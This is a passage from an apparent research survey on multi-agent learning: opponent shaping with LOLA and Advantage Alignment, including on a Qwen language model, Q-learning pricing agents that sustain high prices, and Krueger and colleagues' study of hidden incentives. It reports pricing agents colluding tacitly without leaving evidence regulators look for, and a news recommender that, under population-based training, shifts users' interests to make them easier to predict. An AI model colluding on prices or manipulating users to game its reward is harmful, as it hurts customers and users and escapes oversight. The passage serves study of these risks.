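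Training an agent on its own reward did raise that reward when its opponent stayed fixed. The same method produced the poor results above, but here only one player was learning.

The other experiment kept both players learning and changed the reward. Piche and colleagues gave each agent the sum of both agents' payoffs. In the memoryless game this sum is

(1 − p + 3q) + (1 − q + 3p) = 2 + 2p + 2q

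so each player's slope is +2 and training leads to cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 with each other, against 27.5 for agents trained on their own payoffs. The models were evidently able to find the cooperative solution and carry it out. They had missed it earlier because of what each of them was rewarded for.

However, the slope of +2 is the same whatever the other player does, so an agent trained on this reward has no incentive to withhold cooperation. When the sum-trained agents met greedy ones, they earned 17.5 and the greedy agents earned 50.6. This was not a failure by their specified reward, since the two payoffs total 68.1, compared with 55 for two greedy agents, but it was a failure for an owner who wanted her agent to earn coins. The plain sum is therefore a poor choice for an agent that will meet unfamiliar agents.

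### Shaping the opponent's learning

The alternative is to keep each agent's own reward and change the update, so that it takes account of the other player's learning. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues introduced it with a method called LOLA, after the initials of their title. An ordinary policy-gradient learner, which they call naive, raises its return V¹(θ¹, θ²), where θ¹ and θ² are the numbers that determine the two policies. A LOLA agent instead raises

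V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

where Δθ² is the change that a naive opponent would make in its next update. This adds a term to the gradient. The term multiplies the effect of a change in the opponent's policy on the agent's return by the effect of the agent's policy on the direction in which the opponent moves.

In the memoryless game the second factor is zero because the opponent's slope is −1 whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot shape the opponent's learning. If the agent remembers the last round, the earlier formula applies with the roles reversed. The opponent's slope is then −1 + 3γ(a − b), where a and b are the agent's own probabilities. The agent can make this slope positive by cooperating more after the opponent cooperates and less after it defects. LOLA's updates move the agent in that direction because it gains more reward from the opponent's cooperation than it loses by cooperating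 itself.

With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round and played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent received −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, both better than the average for naive pairs. An agent therefore earned more with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever method the other player used.

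LOLA assumes a naive opponent, which is false when the opponent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) reports that for this reason LOLA agents behave "arrogantly", as if they could shape others without adapting themselves, and that LOLA's extra term can push players away from a stable outcome. The computation needed for this term also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules out using LOLA on language models.

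### Advantage Alignment, term by term

A cheaper method starts from a different assumption about the opponent. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, suppose that the opponent picks actions more often the higher their estimated return, and that the agent can influence those estimates through its own behaviour. The resulting update uses advantages. A player's advantage in round t, written Aₜ, is the return that follows from the actions taken in that round minus the average return from the same situation. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes the agent's action in round t more likely in proportion to its own advantage A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces this by

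A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …)

The bracket adds up the agent's own past advantages, with recent rounds counting most. It is positive if things have lately gone better for the agent than expected. A²ₜ is the opponent's advantage in the present round, which is positive if the opponent is now doing well. The number β scales the whole added term. The term reinforces actions that benefit the opponent if the agent's recent past has been good, and actions that hurt the opponent if it has been bad.

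Suppose that both players in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperate half the time in every situation, so each expects 2 a round, and let β = 1 and γ = 0.9. In the second round, cooperating gives the agent an average advantage of −0.5 and the opponent one of +1.5. The agent's advantage in the first round depends on what both players did in that round.

| First round | Agent's advantage in it | Ordinary weight on cooperating next | Weight with Advantage Alignment |
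|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | +1 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| **Only the agent defected** | +2 | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| **Only the opponent defected** | −2 | −0.5 | −2.9 |
| **Both defected** | −1 | −0.5 | −1.7 |

The ordinary update makes cooperation less likely after every outcome, while the new one makes it more likely exactly when the opponent has just cooperated, which is the rule of tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues found that agents trained with the new update on the repeated game learned to play something close to tit-for-tat.

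The method also worked in larger games. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Duque and colleagues scored five copies of an agent playing alongside two greedy ones, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a trained exploiter gets 1. Their agent scored 1.63 and the next best agent 0.94, though the 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for games with several opponents, which adds one such term for each opponent.

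### Advantage Alignment on language models

Piche and colleagues adapted the method to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it part of the time against its own earlier versions, so that it would not learn to play only against its latest copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents earned close to 3 a round with each other, punished defectors, and went back to cooperating once the other player did. In Split No-Comm, they averaged 109.8 with each other, compared with 82.5 for greedy pairs. With β set to 0 and everything else unchanged, every run ended in greedy play.

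The Trust-and-Split results allow a fuller comparison. Each entry in the table below is the row agent's average reward per round when it plays the column agent.

| | Trained on own payoff | Trained on the sum | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on own payoff** | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| **Trained on the sum** | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

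The table can also be read as a game in which each owner chooses one of the three agents. If the other owner chooses Advantage Alignment, the best choice is also Advantage Alignment, which gets 41.6, while a greedy agent would get 30.0. If the other owner chooses a greedy agent, a greedy agent is still slightly better, at 27.5 compared with 26.2. Two Advantage Alignment agents are therefore an equilibrium, as are two greedy agents. Two sum-trained agents are not, because either owner would do a little better by switching to a greedy one. Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs.

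A direct test supports this. When the researchers froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new model against them on its own reward alone, the new model could not exploit them and learned to cooperate. It had a partner that already reciprocated, which neither agent has when both start untrained.

The method is not yet reliable. About two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and when the settings were transferred to another model, Olmo 3, all three runs collapsed into malformed text. Each agent's update during training also requires the other agent's advantages, which rival firms would be unlikely to share.

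### A new objective or a new way to pursue the old one?

A reciprocating agent's update is derived only from its own return, even though the agent looks as if it has acquired some concern for the other player. The opponent's advantage appears in the update because the opponent will respond to it. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) described LOLA's strategies as "self-interested yet collaborative", and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) also attributes the cooperation to the learning rule, while the agents remain self-interested.

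The way Advantage Alignment agents treat easily exploited partners supports this reading. In the table above, they scored 44.9 with sum-trained partners, who scored 37.1. In Split No-Comm, they scored 134 with unconditional cooperators, who scored 102.7. Training for the common good would give an agent no extra reward for taking the larger share.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes M-FOS, a stronger form of shaping that treats each whole game as a single move in a longer game against the opponent's learning process. Trained on its own reward, with the same payoffs as LOLA, M-FOS averaged −0.71 against an opponent that could look up its next policy and work out a near-best reply, compared with the −1 it would have received from mutual cooperation. M-FOS punished defection but reciprocated cooperation only most of the time, so the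 opponent's best reply was always to cooperate, even though it earned less than M-FOS. When the researchers used the same shaping method but trained M-FOS on the average reward of all players instead, it led its opponents to full cooperation.

Still, Advantage Alignment changes what the training process selects for as well as the means. In theory, β describes the opponent, measuring how strongly its choices follow its estimates of return. In practice, Piche and colleagues tried several values and kept, for each game, the smallest that reliably moved training away from greedy play. They thus built their preference for cooperation into a setting of the algorithm and left the specified reward unchanged. If β is too large, the added term can outweigh the agent's interest in its own payoff. The researchers saw agents produce negative advantages for themselves, because the product of two negative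 advantages is positive and the update reinforces it. Duque and colleagues prove that the added term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so it would not change the behaviour of two agents that already always defect. It does influence which equilibrium the agents reach from an ordinary start.

Without such a term, an owner could inspect her agent's training closely and find nothing wrong with it. Suppose the two paint shops' agents each start by charging the high price with probability 0.8 and update every night as in the first example. Each update raises the shop's daily profit by 0.1 when tested against the rival's policy of that day, so over eight nights the agent's own changes add 0.8. The rival's changes over the same nights cost the shop 2.4. Each shop's daily profit therefore falls from 2.6 to 1, even though both agents have followed the specified reward at every step.

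## When Q-learning agents cooperate or keep prices high, are they optimising?

Independent agents trained by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns, often settle on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In simulated markets, they often settle on prices well above the competitive level without being told to or being able to communicate.

Q-learning agents may keep prices high because they have learned to punish undercutting, so an agent that cut its price would lose more profit later than it gained now. In that case, each agent is playing a best response, or something close to one. Or a price cut may be profitable, but the agents have failed to learn this. Prices can look the same in both cases, but in a simulation researchers can inspect the agents' Q-tables to see what each agent would do in any situation.

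### Pricing agents that punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments. Two simulated firms sell similar products, and a firm that charges more than its rival loses some but not all of its customers. In each period, each firm's agent picks one of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and the monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. Each agent remembers both prices from the previous period, so it distinguishes 225 situations, and its table has 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation.

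The agents began by choosing at random and explored less over time. A session ended once neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. At a middling setting, sessions lasted 850,000 periods on average. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, with 1,000 sessions for each. They measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level. Average profits were between 70% and 90% across all combinations.

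They then applied the best-deviation test described earlier. At the setting they studied most closely, average profit was 84.9% on this scale. In about half the sessions both agents were playing an exact best response in the situations that came up, and on average an agent gave up only 0.2% of its return. Sessions that ended in an exact equilibrium had an average profit of 85.4%, slightly above the average for all sessions. If the high prices came from poor optimisation, these sessions should have had lower profits.

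To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues let each pair of agents settle on prices, then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its own price in the next period, and both then returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. Where both had settled on a price of 1.78, for a product that costs 1 to make, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. Given this reaction, the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it typically lowered the discounted profit of the agent that made it by 3 to 4%.

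After a small forced price cut, both agents set prices below the cut price in the next period. This is much easier to explain as punishment than as prices merely drifting back to a resting point.

The researchers also took away the conditions that punishment needs. Agents without memory can't respond to a price cut, and their prices ended up only slightly above the competitive level. Agents with little patience don't care about the response. At γ = 0.35 profit fell to 16%, and since the available prices didn't include the exact competitive one, rounding alone could account for up to 12%. (Below that, profit rose a little again, against the theory. The researchers suspect that a lower γ also changes the effective speed of learning.)

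Grim trigger never appeared in these experiments, although it is an equilibrium and economists often use it to model collusion. Because the agents explore, one of them would eventually defect by accident, and two grim-trigger agents would then keep prices low until both happened to try high prices at the same time. Exploration therefore rules out some of the equilibria that the folk theorem allows, because their strategies can't recover from an accidental defection.

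The evidence for optimisation is weaker in harder markets. Average profit was 64% with three firms and 56% with four, and the agents still used punishments. When one firm entered and left the market at random, profit fell below 60%, fewer than 10% of sessions ended in equilibrium, and agents missed profitable price cuts in a sizeable fraction of cases. Prices in that market still stayed well above the competitive level.

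### From always defecting to win-stay lose-shift

Simulations show that punishment strategies emerge but not why. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners that start out always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma reach win-stay lose-shift. Each agent remembers one round and plays against a copy of itself that uses the same Q-table. The starting estimates must be optimistic, but not too optimistic.

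With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection has to start between 10 and about 19.5. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation has to start between 19.5 and 30, and above the estimate for defecting after mutual defection. The table below shows a run with starting estimates that meet these conditions, a step size of 0.1 and no exploration. The first round comes after mutual defection.

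| Estimate | Start | After 69 rounds | After 76 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect after mutual defection** | 20 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| **Cooperate after mutual defection** | 15 | 15.0 | 19.0 |
| **Defect after mutual cooperation** | 28 | 28.0 | 24.9 |
| **Cooperate after mutual cooperation** | 25 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

At first both agents defect every round and earn 1, so the estimate for defecting falls towards its true value of 10. After 69 rounds it drops just below 15, and both agents try cooperating. They then alternate, cooperating after mutual defection and defecting after mutual cooperation. Each joint defection earns 1, which lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation. Once that estimate falls below 25, the agents keep cooperating, and the estimate for doing so rises towards 30.

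If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had started below 10, the agents would never have left mutual defection. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation had started below 19.5, they would have alternated between cooperating and defecting for ever.

The agents reach an equilibrium without learning what sustains it. Because both use the same table and see the same history, they always act alike, so a round in which only one defects never happens. They would defect after such a round only because their starting table had them defecting everywhere, and this untested response deters defection. The agents also underestimate the return to a single defection. Their estimate is 24.9, because it comes from rounds in which both defected, while the true return, as calculated earlier, is 29.2.

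With exploration, one-sided defections occur and the theorem is weaker. If the step size and exploration rate are small enough, the agents very probably reach either win-stay lose-shift or a policy called lose-shift, which cooperates only after mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues count both as cooperative, although two lose-shift players cooperate only every other round and are not in equilibrium.

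In simulations by Bertrand and colleagues with γ = 0.6, agents with small exploration rates learned win-stay lose-shift, while agents with a constant rate of 0.2 did not cooperate. A small neural network trained by a similar method also learned win-stay lose-shift, after initial training against a random opponent. The proof depends on the agents sharing a table, which two rival firms would not do. Bertrand and colleagues also cite simulations in which agents with separate tables keep changing strategy but mostly play win-stay lose-shift.

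### Cooperation without memory

Against an agent without memory, the best response in the prisoner's dilemma is always to defect. Yet Banchio and Mantegazza found in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) that Q-learners without memory can cooperate most of the time.

In this game, two players each have two dollars, which they may put into a pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2, then shared equally. At g = 1.5 this is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, on a different scale. Each agent estimates only the value of cooperating and the value of defecting. In simulations with 10% exploration and high starting estimates, the agents learned to defect steadily only when g was low. When g was high, they mostly cooperated, with irregular spells of defection.

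Suppose both agents currently prefer to cooperate. Occasionally one of them defects as an experiment and receives 4, so its estimate for defecting gradually rises until it exceeds its estimate for cooperating. That agent then starts defecting regularly. Its partner, which now earns 0 by cooperating, soon switches too.

Both agents now earn 1 a round, and their estimates for defecting fall fast because they update those estimates almost every round. They rarely cooperate in this phase, so their estimates for cooperating barely move and still reflect the time when the other player cooperated too. Soon cooperating looks better again, and the agents return to it at almost the same time, before either has learned how badly cooperation does against a defector.

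Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Their formulas, applied to payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 with 10% exploration, imply that both agents prefer cooperating about 97% of the time. One can then work out what the agents experience:

| | When the agent cooperates | When the agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of rounds in which the partner cooperates** | 95% | 62% |
| **Agent's average reward** | 2.85 | 2.85 |
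| **Average reward if the partner's choice were unrelated** | 2.77 | 3.77 |

The partner cooperates in 92% of rounds and never reacts to the agent's previous move. But many of the agent's defections fall in phases when the partner is defecting too, so in the agent's experience the partner is 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the agent does. The partner's cooperation is worth 3 to the agent, so this difference adds about 3 × 1/3 = 1 to the estimated payoff from cooperating. The agent also gives up 1 by cooperating, so the two actions look equally good. This correlation in timing affects the agent's estimates in the same way as reciprocity would.

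More exploration breaks the coupling, because the agents then keep learning about the action they don't prefer. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that defection is the only outcome once the exploration rate reaches

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

which is 0.42 at g = 1.5 and 0.67 at g = 1.8, much more than researchers normally use. Below that rate the agents may end up in either outcome, depending on their starting estimates. The proof treats learning as a smooth process in continuous time and assumes that both agents start with the same estimates. Simulations with different starting estimates are chaotic, but on average they look similar.

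Another remedy is to update both estimates after every round, using what the other action would have earned against the partner's actual move. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so the agent learns to defect. Banchio and Mantegazza also give a pricing example, with two firms that charge either 0.5 or 2. Ordinary Q-learners can settle on the high price and earn 1 each, while those that update both estimates settle on the low price and earn 0.625 each, despite having better information about their own profits. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found the same contrast in simulations with 100 prices.

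The cooperating agents may not be making a mistake. Each fails the best-response test, because it could earn 1 more per round by defecting if its partner's current policy stayed fixed. But the partner is learning. If an owner replaced her agent with one that always defects, the partner would learn to defect too, and her average reward would fall from about 2.85 to 1.15.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

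The memoryless agents in the 2020 pricing experiments charged nearly competitive prices, while those of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes charged high ones. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) traced the difference to how the agents explore. They call collusion genuine if punishments keep prices high, and spurious if prices are high only because the agents are missing chances to earn more.

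Asker, Fershtman and Pakes used optimistic starting values. The agent's estimate of each action's value starts far too high, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Each action it tries earns less than estimated, which lowers that estimate, so the agent moves on to other actions until the estimates have come down to realistic levels. This makes the agent explore without random moves. The 2020 experiments used neutral starting values and random exploration that faded over time.

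Calvano and colleagues tested both methods in the same market, where two identical products cost 1 per unit to make and customers pay up to 2. When the agents had no memory, those that explored at random almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07, while those with optimistic starting values settled on substantially higher prices. Optimistic agents also charged high prices when they could remember the last period but gave almost no weight to future profits. They did not punish a forced price cut in either case.

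Agents that had a memory and explored at random priced competitively when they were impatient, but when they were patient enough, they earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and punished price cuts.

The difference probably arises because an optimistic agent may try a low price only while its rival is also trying low prices. The result is poor, so the agent lowers its estimate for that price and never tries it against a rival charging a high price. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) report in *Learning to Charge More* that Abada and Lambin also attribute apparently collusive outcomes to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated algorithms.

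But poor exploration can't explain all the high prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes also tested agents that updated all their estimates in every period, which protects against spurious collusion. Calvano and colleagues point out that genuine collusion still emerged among these agents where it was feasible, even though the agents' updates assumed that rivals would price competitively. Optimistic starting values don't always produce a mistake either, since they led the agents in the proof above to an equilibrium.

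### High prices that nobody tested

Chica and colleagues analyse how a high price can become permanent simply because the firms never try anything else. Their firms remember the previous period's prices and explore for a limited time, choosing prices at random but favouring those with higher estimated values. After that, they always charge the price with the highest estimate. All the estimates can start at zero.

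Suppose that, by chance, every firm charges the same high price in every period of exploration. Each firm's estimate for that price rises above zero, and its other estimates don't change. When exploration ends, the firms keep charging that price. None of them ever undercut the others, so they have not learned that undercutting would increase their profit, and no firm has punished another.

This argument requires only that the price be profitable, not that it be high. The two paint shops' agents could lock in the low price in the same way if they both happened to choose it throughout. Here, the random choices made during exploration determine which price they lock in, rather than the rewards.

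The theorem's lower limit on the probability of ending up this way comes from the single path on which nobody ever deviates. Lock-in is therefore possible, but not necessarily common. Such a run of identical choices would be very unlikely with a long exploration period, and Chica and colleagues do not work out how often each outcome occurs.

Three of the strategies that Q-learning agents could end up with keep prices high. Under naive collusion, a firm charges the high price whatever happened before. This is an equilibrium only if charging the high price is already an equilibrium in a single round. The other two are grim trigger and a strategy that raises prices step by step. Once the price is high, all three can produce the same unbroken record of high prices.

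A learner can miss the best price even without rivals. Chica and colleagues cite Rothschild's 1974 work on a seller who learns about demand only by charging prices. Even if this seller experiments optimally, it may permanently settle on a price that is not the most profitable.

The problem is worse for pricing programs that ignore rivals. Calvano and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt of revenue-management systems, which set prices for products such as hotel rooms and airline seats. Some of these systems estimate how demand depends on their own price without accounting for competitors' prices. Suppose two paint shops use such systems and happen to raise their prices in the same week. Each loses few customers because the other has raised its price too. Each program then estimates that price hardly affects demand and recommends another increase.

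The result, sometimes called collusion by mistake, can occur without any memory of the rival's prices or any threat. As with spontaneous coupling, the program attributes to its own price an effect that came from the rival's price changing at the same time.

### Exploration, learning rates and starting values

In these results, the outcome depends heavily on settings unrelated to the reward. Exploration matters most, and it can have opposite effects depending on whether the agents have memory. Without memory, more exploration leads to defection or competitive prices. For the agents with memory in the 2020 pricing experiments, profits tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and the learning rate was low, and more exploration also made equilibrium play much more common. If extra exploration during training lowers the final prices, this suggests the agents had been missing profitable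 price cuts. If prices stay high or rise, punishment is the more likely explanation.

Whether the agents stop exploring also matters. In the pricing experiments exploration faded, so the agents eventually faced a rival whose behaviour was stable. Exploring at a constant rate adds permanent noise, and with too much noise win-stay lose-shift is no longer an equilibrium. Compte (2023) notes in *Q-learning with biased policy rules* that memory was essential in the 2020 experiments because agents without it can't sustain collusion once exploration fades. The cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza describe need exploration to continue, but at a low rate.

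The learning rate, called the step size earlier, determines how long the starting estimates matter. At a rate of 0.25, an entry the agent has updated four times still takes more than 30% of its value from the starting estimate (0.75⁴ = 0.32). An agent that explores little may therefore be acting largely on estimates its programmer chose. In the 2020 experiments, the agents explored enough to overwrite most of these estimates, and changing the starting values moved average profits somewhat but left them well above 70%. Profits were lowest when the starting estimates were based on a rival who always charged the competitive price or played grim trigger, and close to the monopoly level when the estimates started very high and the agents made no random moves.

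After a bad start, memoryless agents can find it hard to escape low-reward phases in which both players mostly defect, which Compte calls Q-traps. Escape usually requires both players to try cooperating at the same time, because a lone cooperator earns 0 and lowers its estimate of the value of cooperating. If each agent explores in 10% of rounds and then picks either action with equal probability, both will cooperate through exploration in only one round in 400 (0.05 × 0.05).

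In Banchio and Mantegazza's continuous-time model, such coincidences can't happen, so a pair that starts in the trap stays there. Compte finds that random payoffs make the trap harder to escape, especially if each player's payoff varies separately, because the two players' estimates then diverge.

An agent's learned strategy may also be useless with a different partner. When the 2020 researchers paired agents from different sessions, average profit at first fell from 85% to about 20%, so the earlier success depended on the particular pairing.

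### Profit, punishment and intent

How far such play counts as pursuing profit depends on what would happen after a price cut. If the rival would retaliate and the agent's Q-table reflects this, an agent that keeps its price high is choosing the more profitable option. The 2020 experiments give good evidence that patient agents with a memory do this, at least in the situations they normally meet. A spuriously collusive pair also earns high profits, but neither agent has correctly compared them with what it would earn by cutting its price, so high reward is poor evidence that an agent is maximising reward.

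Calvano and colleagues argue that the distinction matters in practice, because firms would soon dismiss algorithms that grossly fail to optimise. That seems right if a firm can easily see how much profit it is missing. It is less clear for coupled agents like those above. An owner who compares her profit of 2.85 with the competitive level of 1 has no reason to complain. If she tries a defecting replacement for a few days, it will look like an improvement, and she will discover the loss only after the rival's agent has adapted.

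The legal question is different because competition authorities typically act against explicit agreements. They look for communication or for evidence that the firms intended to coordinate. Neither kind of pricing agent leaves such evidence, because the programmers gave no instruction to collude and the agents exchanged no messages.

For economists such as Calvano and colleagues, collusion requires a strategy of rewards and punishments that makes high prices worth keeping, whether or not anyone intended it. By this standard, the patient agents with a memory collude, but the coupled agents do not.

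Banchio and Mantegazza nevertheless call spontaneous coupling a form of collusion. They argue that its outcomes are indistinguishable from those of a market where firms punish each other but can't perfectly observe each other's actions. This defines collusion more by its outcome. Customers pay the same high price in both cases, and both would fail the swap-regret audit discussed earlier.

The cause of high prices still matters to a regulator choosing how to lower them. Banchio and Mantegazza show that a market can prevent coupling by giving the agents enough feedback to work out what other choices would have earned. Such feedback wouldn't remove a genuine punishment scheme, because when agents deter each other, no price cut is profitable.

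Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand the pricing software and test it in a simulation of the industry, which they can't do with human managers. They could then force one firm to cut its price and see how its rival responds. If the rival doesn't react and the cut raises the firm's profit, the firm has been missing a more profitable price. If the rival retaliates and the cut loses money, the high price was more profitable, and the software has been doing what its reward specified.

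## Does training select for reward in the current round or for something wider?

In the pricing experiments, agents with a low discount factor γ earned little more than competitive profits because they gave little weight to a rival's later retaliation. At γ = 0, an agent should take whichever action gives the highest reward in the current round, but whether it does also depends on the training procedure.

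A designer may have good reasons to want such a short-sighted agent. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a program that recommends news articles and earns points for correctly predicting what users will click. It can score higher by predicting better, but also by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, which the designer doesn't want. At γ = 0 the program gets no credit for having more predictable users tomorrow, so training should not teach it to drive anyone away.

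Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the reward, and hidden if training nevertheless doesn't lead the agent to that behaviour. They found that an incentive can stop being hidden when a designer wraps a second training procedure around the first, even if the reward and the discount factor γ stay the same.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

Their simplest test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is the agent itself one round earlier. The agent's reward depends on its present action and its previous one:

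| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Agent cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1, so an agent that always cooperates gets 0 a round and one that always defects gets −½. Cooperating is the better choice if the next round counts for more than half as much as the current one. At γ = 0, only the current round counts, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperation is treated as the failure in this game, although it earns more reward over time, because it represents giving up reward now to make later rounds easier, which the designer of the news program wanted to rule out.

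The agent can't see its previous action, so its whole policy is a single probability. If it cooperates with probability p in every round, its average reward is

p − p/2 − ½ = (p − 1)/2

where p is the benefit from its previous action and p/2 is the cost of its present one. A policy-gradient learner at γ = 0 responds only to the cost, so its updates lower p. Krueger and colleagues trained such learners with REINFORCE, and they almost always learned to defect.

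### An outer loop around the learner

The researchers then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate during training. It runs many learners side by side. Every T rounds, it ranks them by their latest reward, replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and makes small random changes to every learner's settings. This is an outer loop, a slower selection process that acts on the results of faster learning, much as biological evolution does. Each learner still trained with REINFORCE at γ = 0 inside this loop.

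The learners often cooperated when populations were large and intervals were short. Under the formula above, a learner that has cooperated throughout the interval gets a higher reward in its last round than one that has defected throughout, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. Between copying steps, REINFORCE lowers p again. Shorter intervals make copying more frequent, and larger populations are more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate persistently.

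The effect also occurs outside games. In another test, a program had to predict two random numbers that were both zero on average, so its best prediction was zero for each. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed all the variation from the other in the next round, making it easy to predict. Ordinary training produced predictions near zero. With population-based training and large populations, the programs often predicted more than 0.5, which made them less accurate in that round but more accurate in the next.

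A process can act as an outer loop without looking like a training method. Suppose the paint shops' software supplier trains every shop's agent on the day's profit at γ = 0, and a low price today brings some customers back tomorrow. No agent's own updates account for the returning customers. But if every month the supplier replaces the agent in the least profitable shop with a copy of the one in the most profitable shop, it selects for agents that happen to attract returning customers. The shop owners would probably be pleased, but the news program's designer would object to the same process.

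### Why a single round's reward can be enough

A longer horizon explains much of this, but not all. The learners also cooperated when T was 1, meaning that the outer loop ran after every round and used only that round's reward.

Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners and no inner loop. All five cooperate and get 0. Then learner 1 defects and gets ½, so the outer loop copies it over learner 2. In the next round learner 2 also gets ½, because it had cooperated in the previous round, but learner 1 now gets −½. If one follows the example further, both defectors get −½ in the next round, while the three cooperators still get 0. The outer loop then overwrites the defectors, and within a few rounds all five cooperate again.

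Defecting looks good for only one round. After that, a learner's present policy is correlated with its previous action, so a learner that cooperates now is probably benefiting from having cooperated before. Selection on the current reward responds to this correlation even though the present action did not cause the benefit.

The researchers tested the two mechanisms separately. To isolate the longer horizon, they replaced the copying step with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to raise the total reward over the last T rounds. This produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1.

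The experiment on the correlation used a Q-learner at γ = 0 with 10% exploration and no outer loop. The agent estimates the value of each action as the average reward that has followed it. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous action usually gets −½ when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. The two estimates can then stay close together and keep the agent returning to cooperation, as in the spontaneous coupling described earlier, but with the agent's own past actions in place of a partner's.

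In ten of the full set of 30 runs, the Q-learners cooperated about 80–90% of the time, a smaller share than the three of five in the paper's main illustration. All 30 runs began with an invented memory of defecting for −½ and a first round set up as if the agent had just cooperated. Without that start, the Q-learners always learned to defect. The correlation can therefore sustain cooperation without an outer loop, but only under narrow conditions.

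### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, moving to a new one after each round. A learner that cooperates still loses ½, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. Since the two compete for survival in the outer loop, cooperating now lowers a learner's rank. The rotation also breaks the correlation, because a different learner took the previous action in each environment.

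Swapping learners between environments brought cooperation down to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. With only ten learners and T = 1, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time, perhaps because each learner returns to the same environment sooner when the population is small. Swapping also stopped the specially initialised Q-learners from cooperating most of the time.

In a simulation of the news program, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the program more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and sped up changes in the mix of users who remained. Swapping did little to reduce these effects. The researchers suggest that swapping is poorly suited to this simulation because the groups of users become less alike,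 so a program that suits one group may not suit another. They built the users' changes into the simulation, so it shows that an outer loop can amplify such changes, but not how large the effect is on real news sites.

### Playing against a copy

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, against an exact copy of itself. The two choose separately and cannot communicate, but their choices are correlated because they are copies. Philosophers have long argued about whether such a correlation is a reason to cooperate.

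Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The agent's choice has no effect on the copy's, so the agent should treat the copy's choice as fixed and defect, which yields 1 more. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that is evidence of the best outcome. If the copy will almost certainly make the same choice, the agent can expect about 3 if it cooperates and about 1 if it defects, so it should cooperate.

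Under both evidential and causal decision theory, an agent should maximise expected payoff, but the two theories use different probabilities to calculate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that, in the causal theory, the probabilities of outcomes depend on the act causally rather than merely evidentially. Evidential decision theory maximises E[R | a], the expected payoff given that the agent takes action a, whereas causal decision theory maximises E[R | do(a)], the expected payoff if something outside the situation set the action to a.

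Newcomb's problem, the standard example in this debate, has the same structure. An agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since their contents are already settled, while evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed one.

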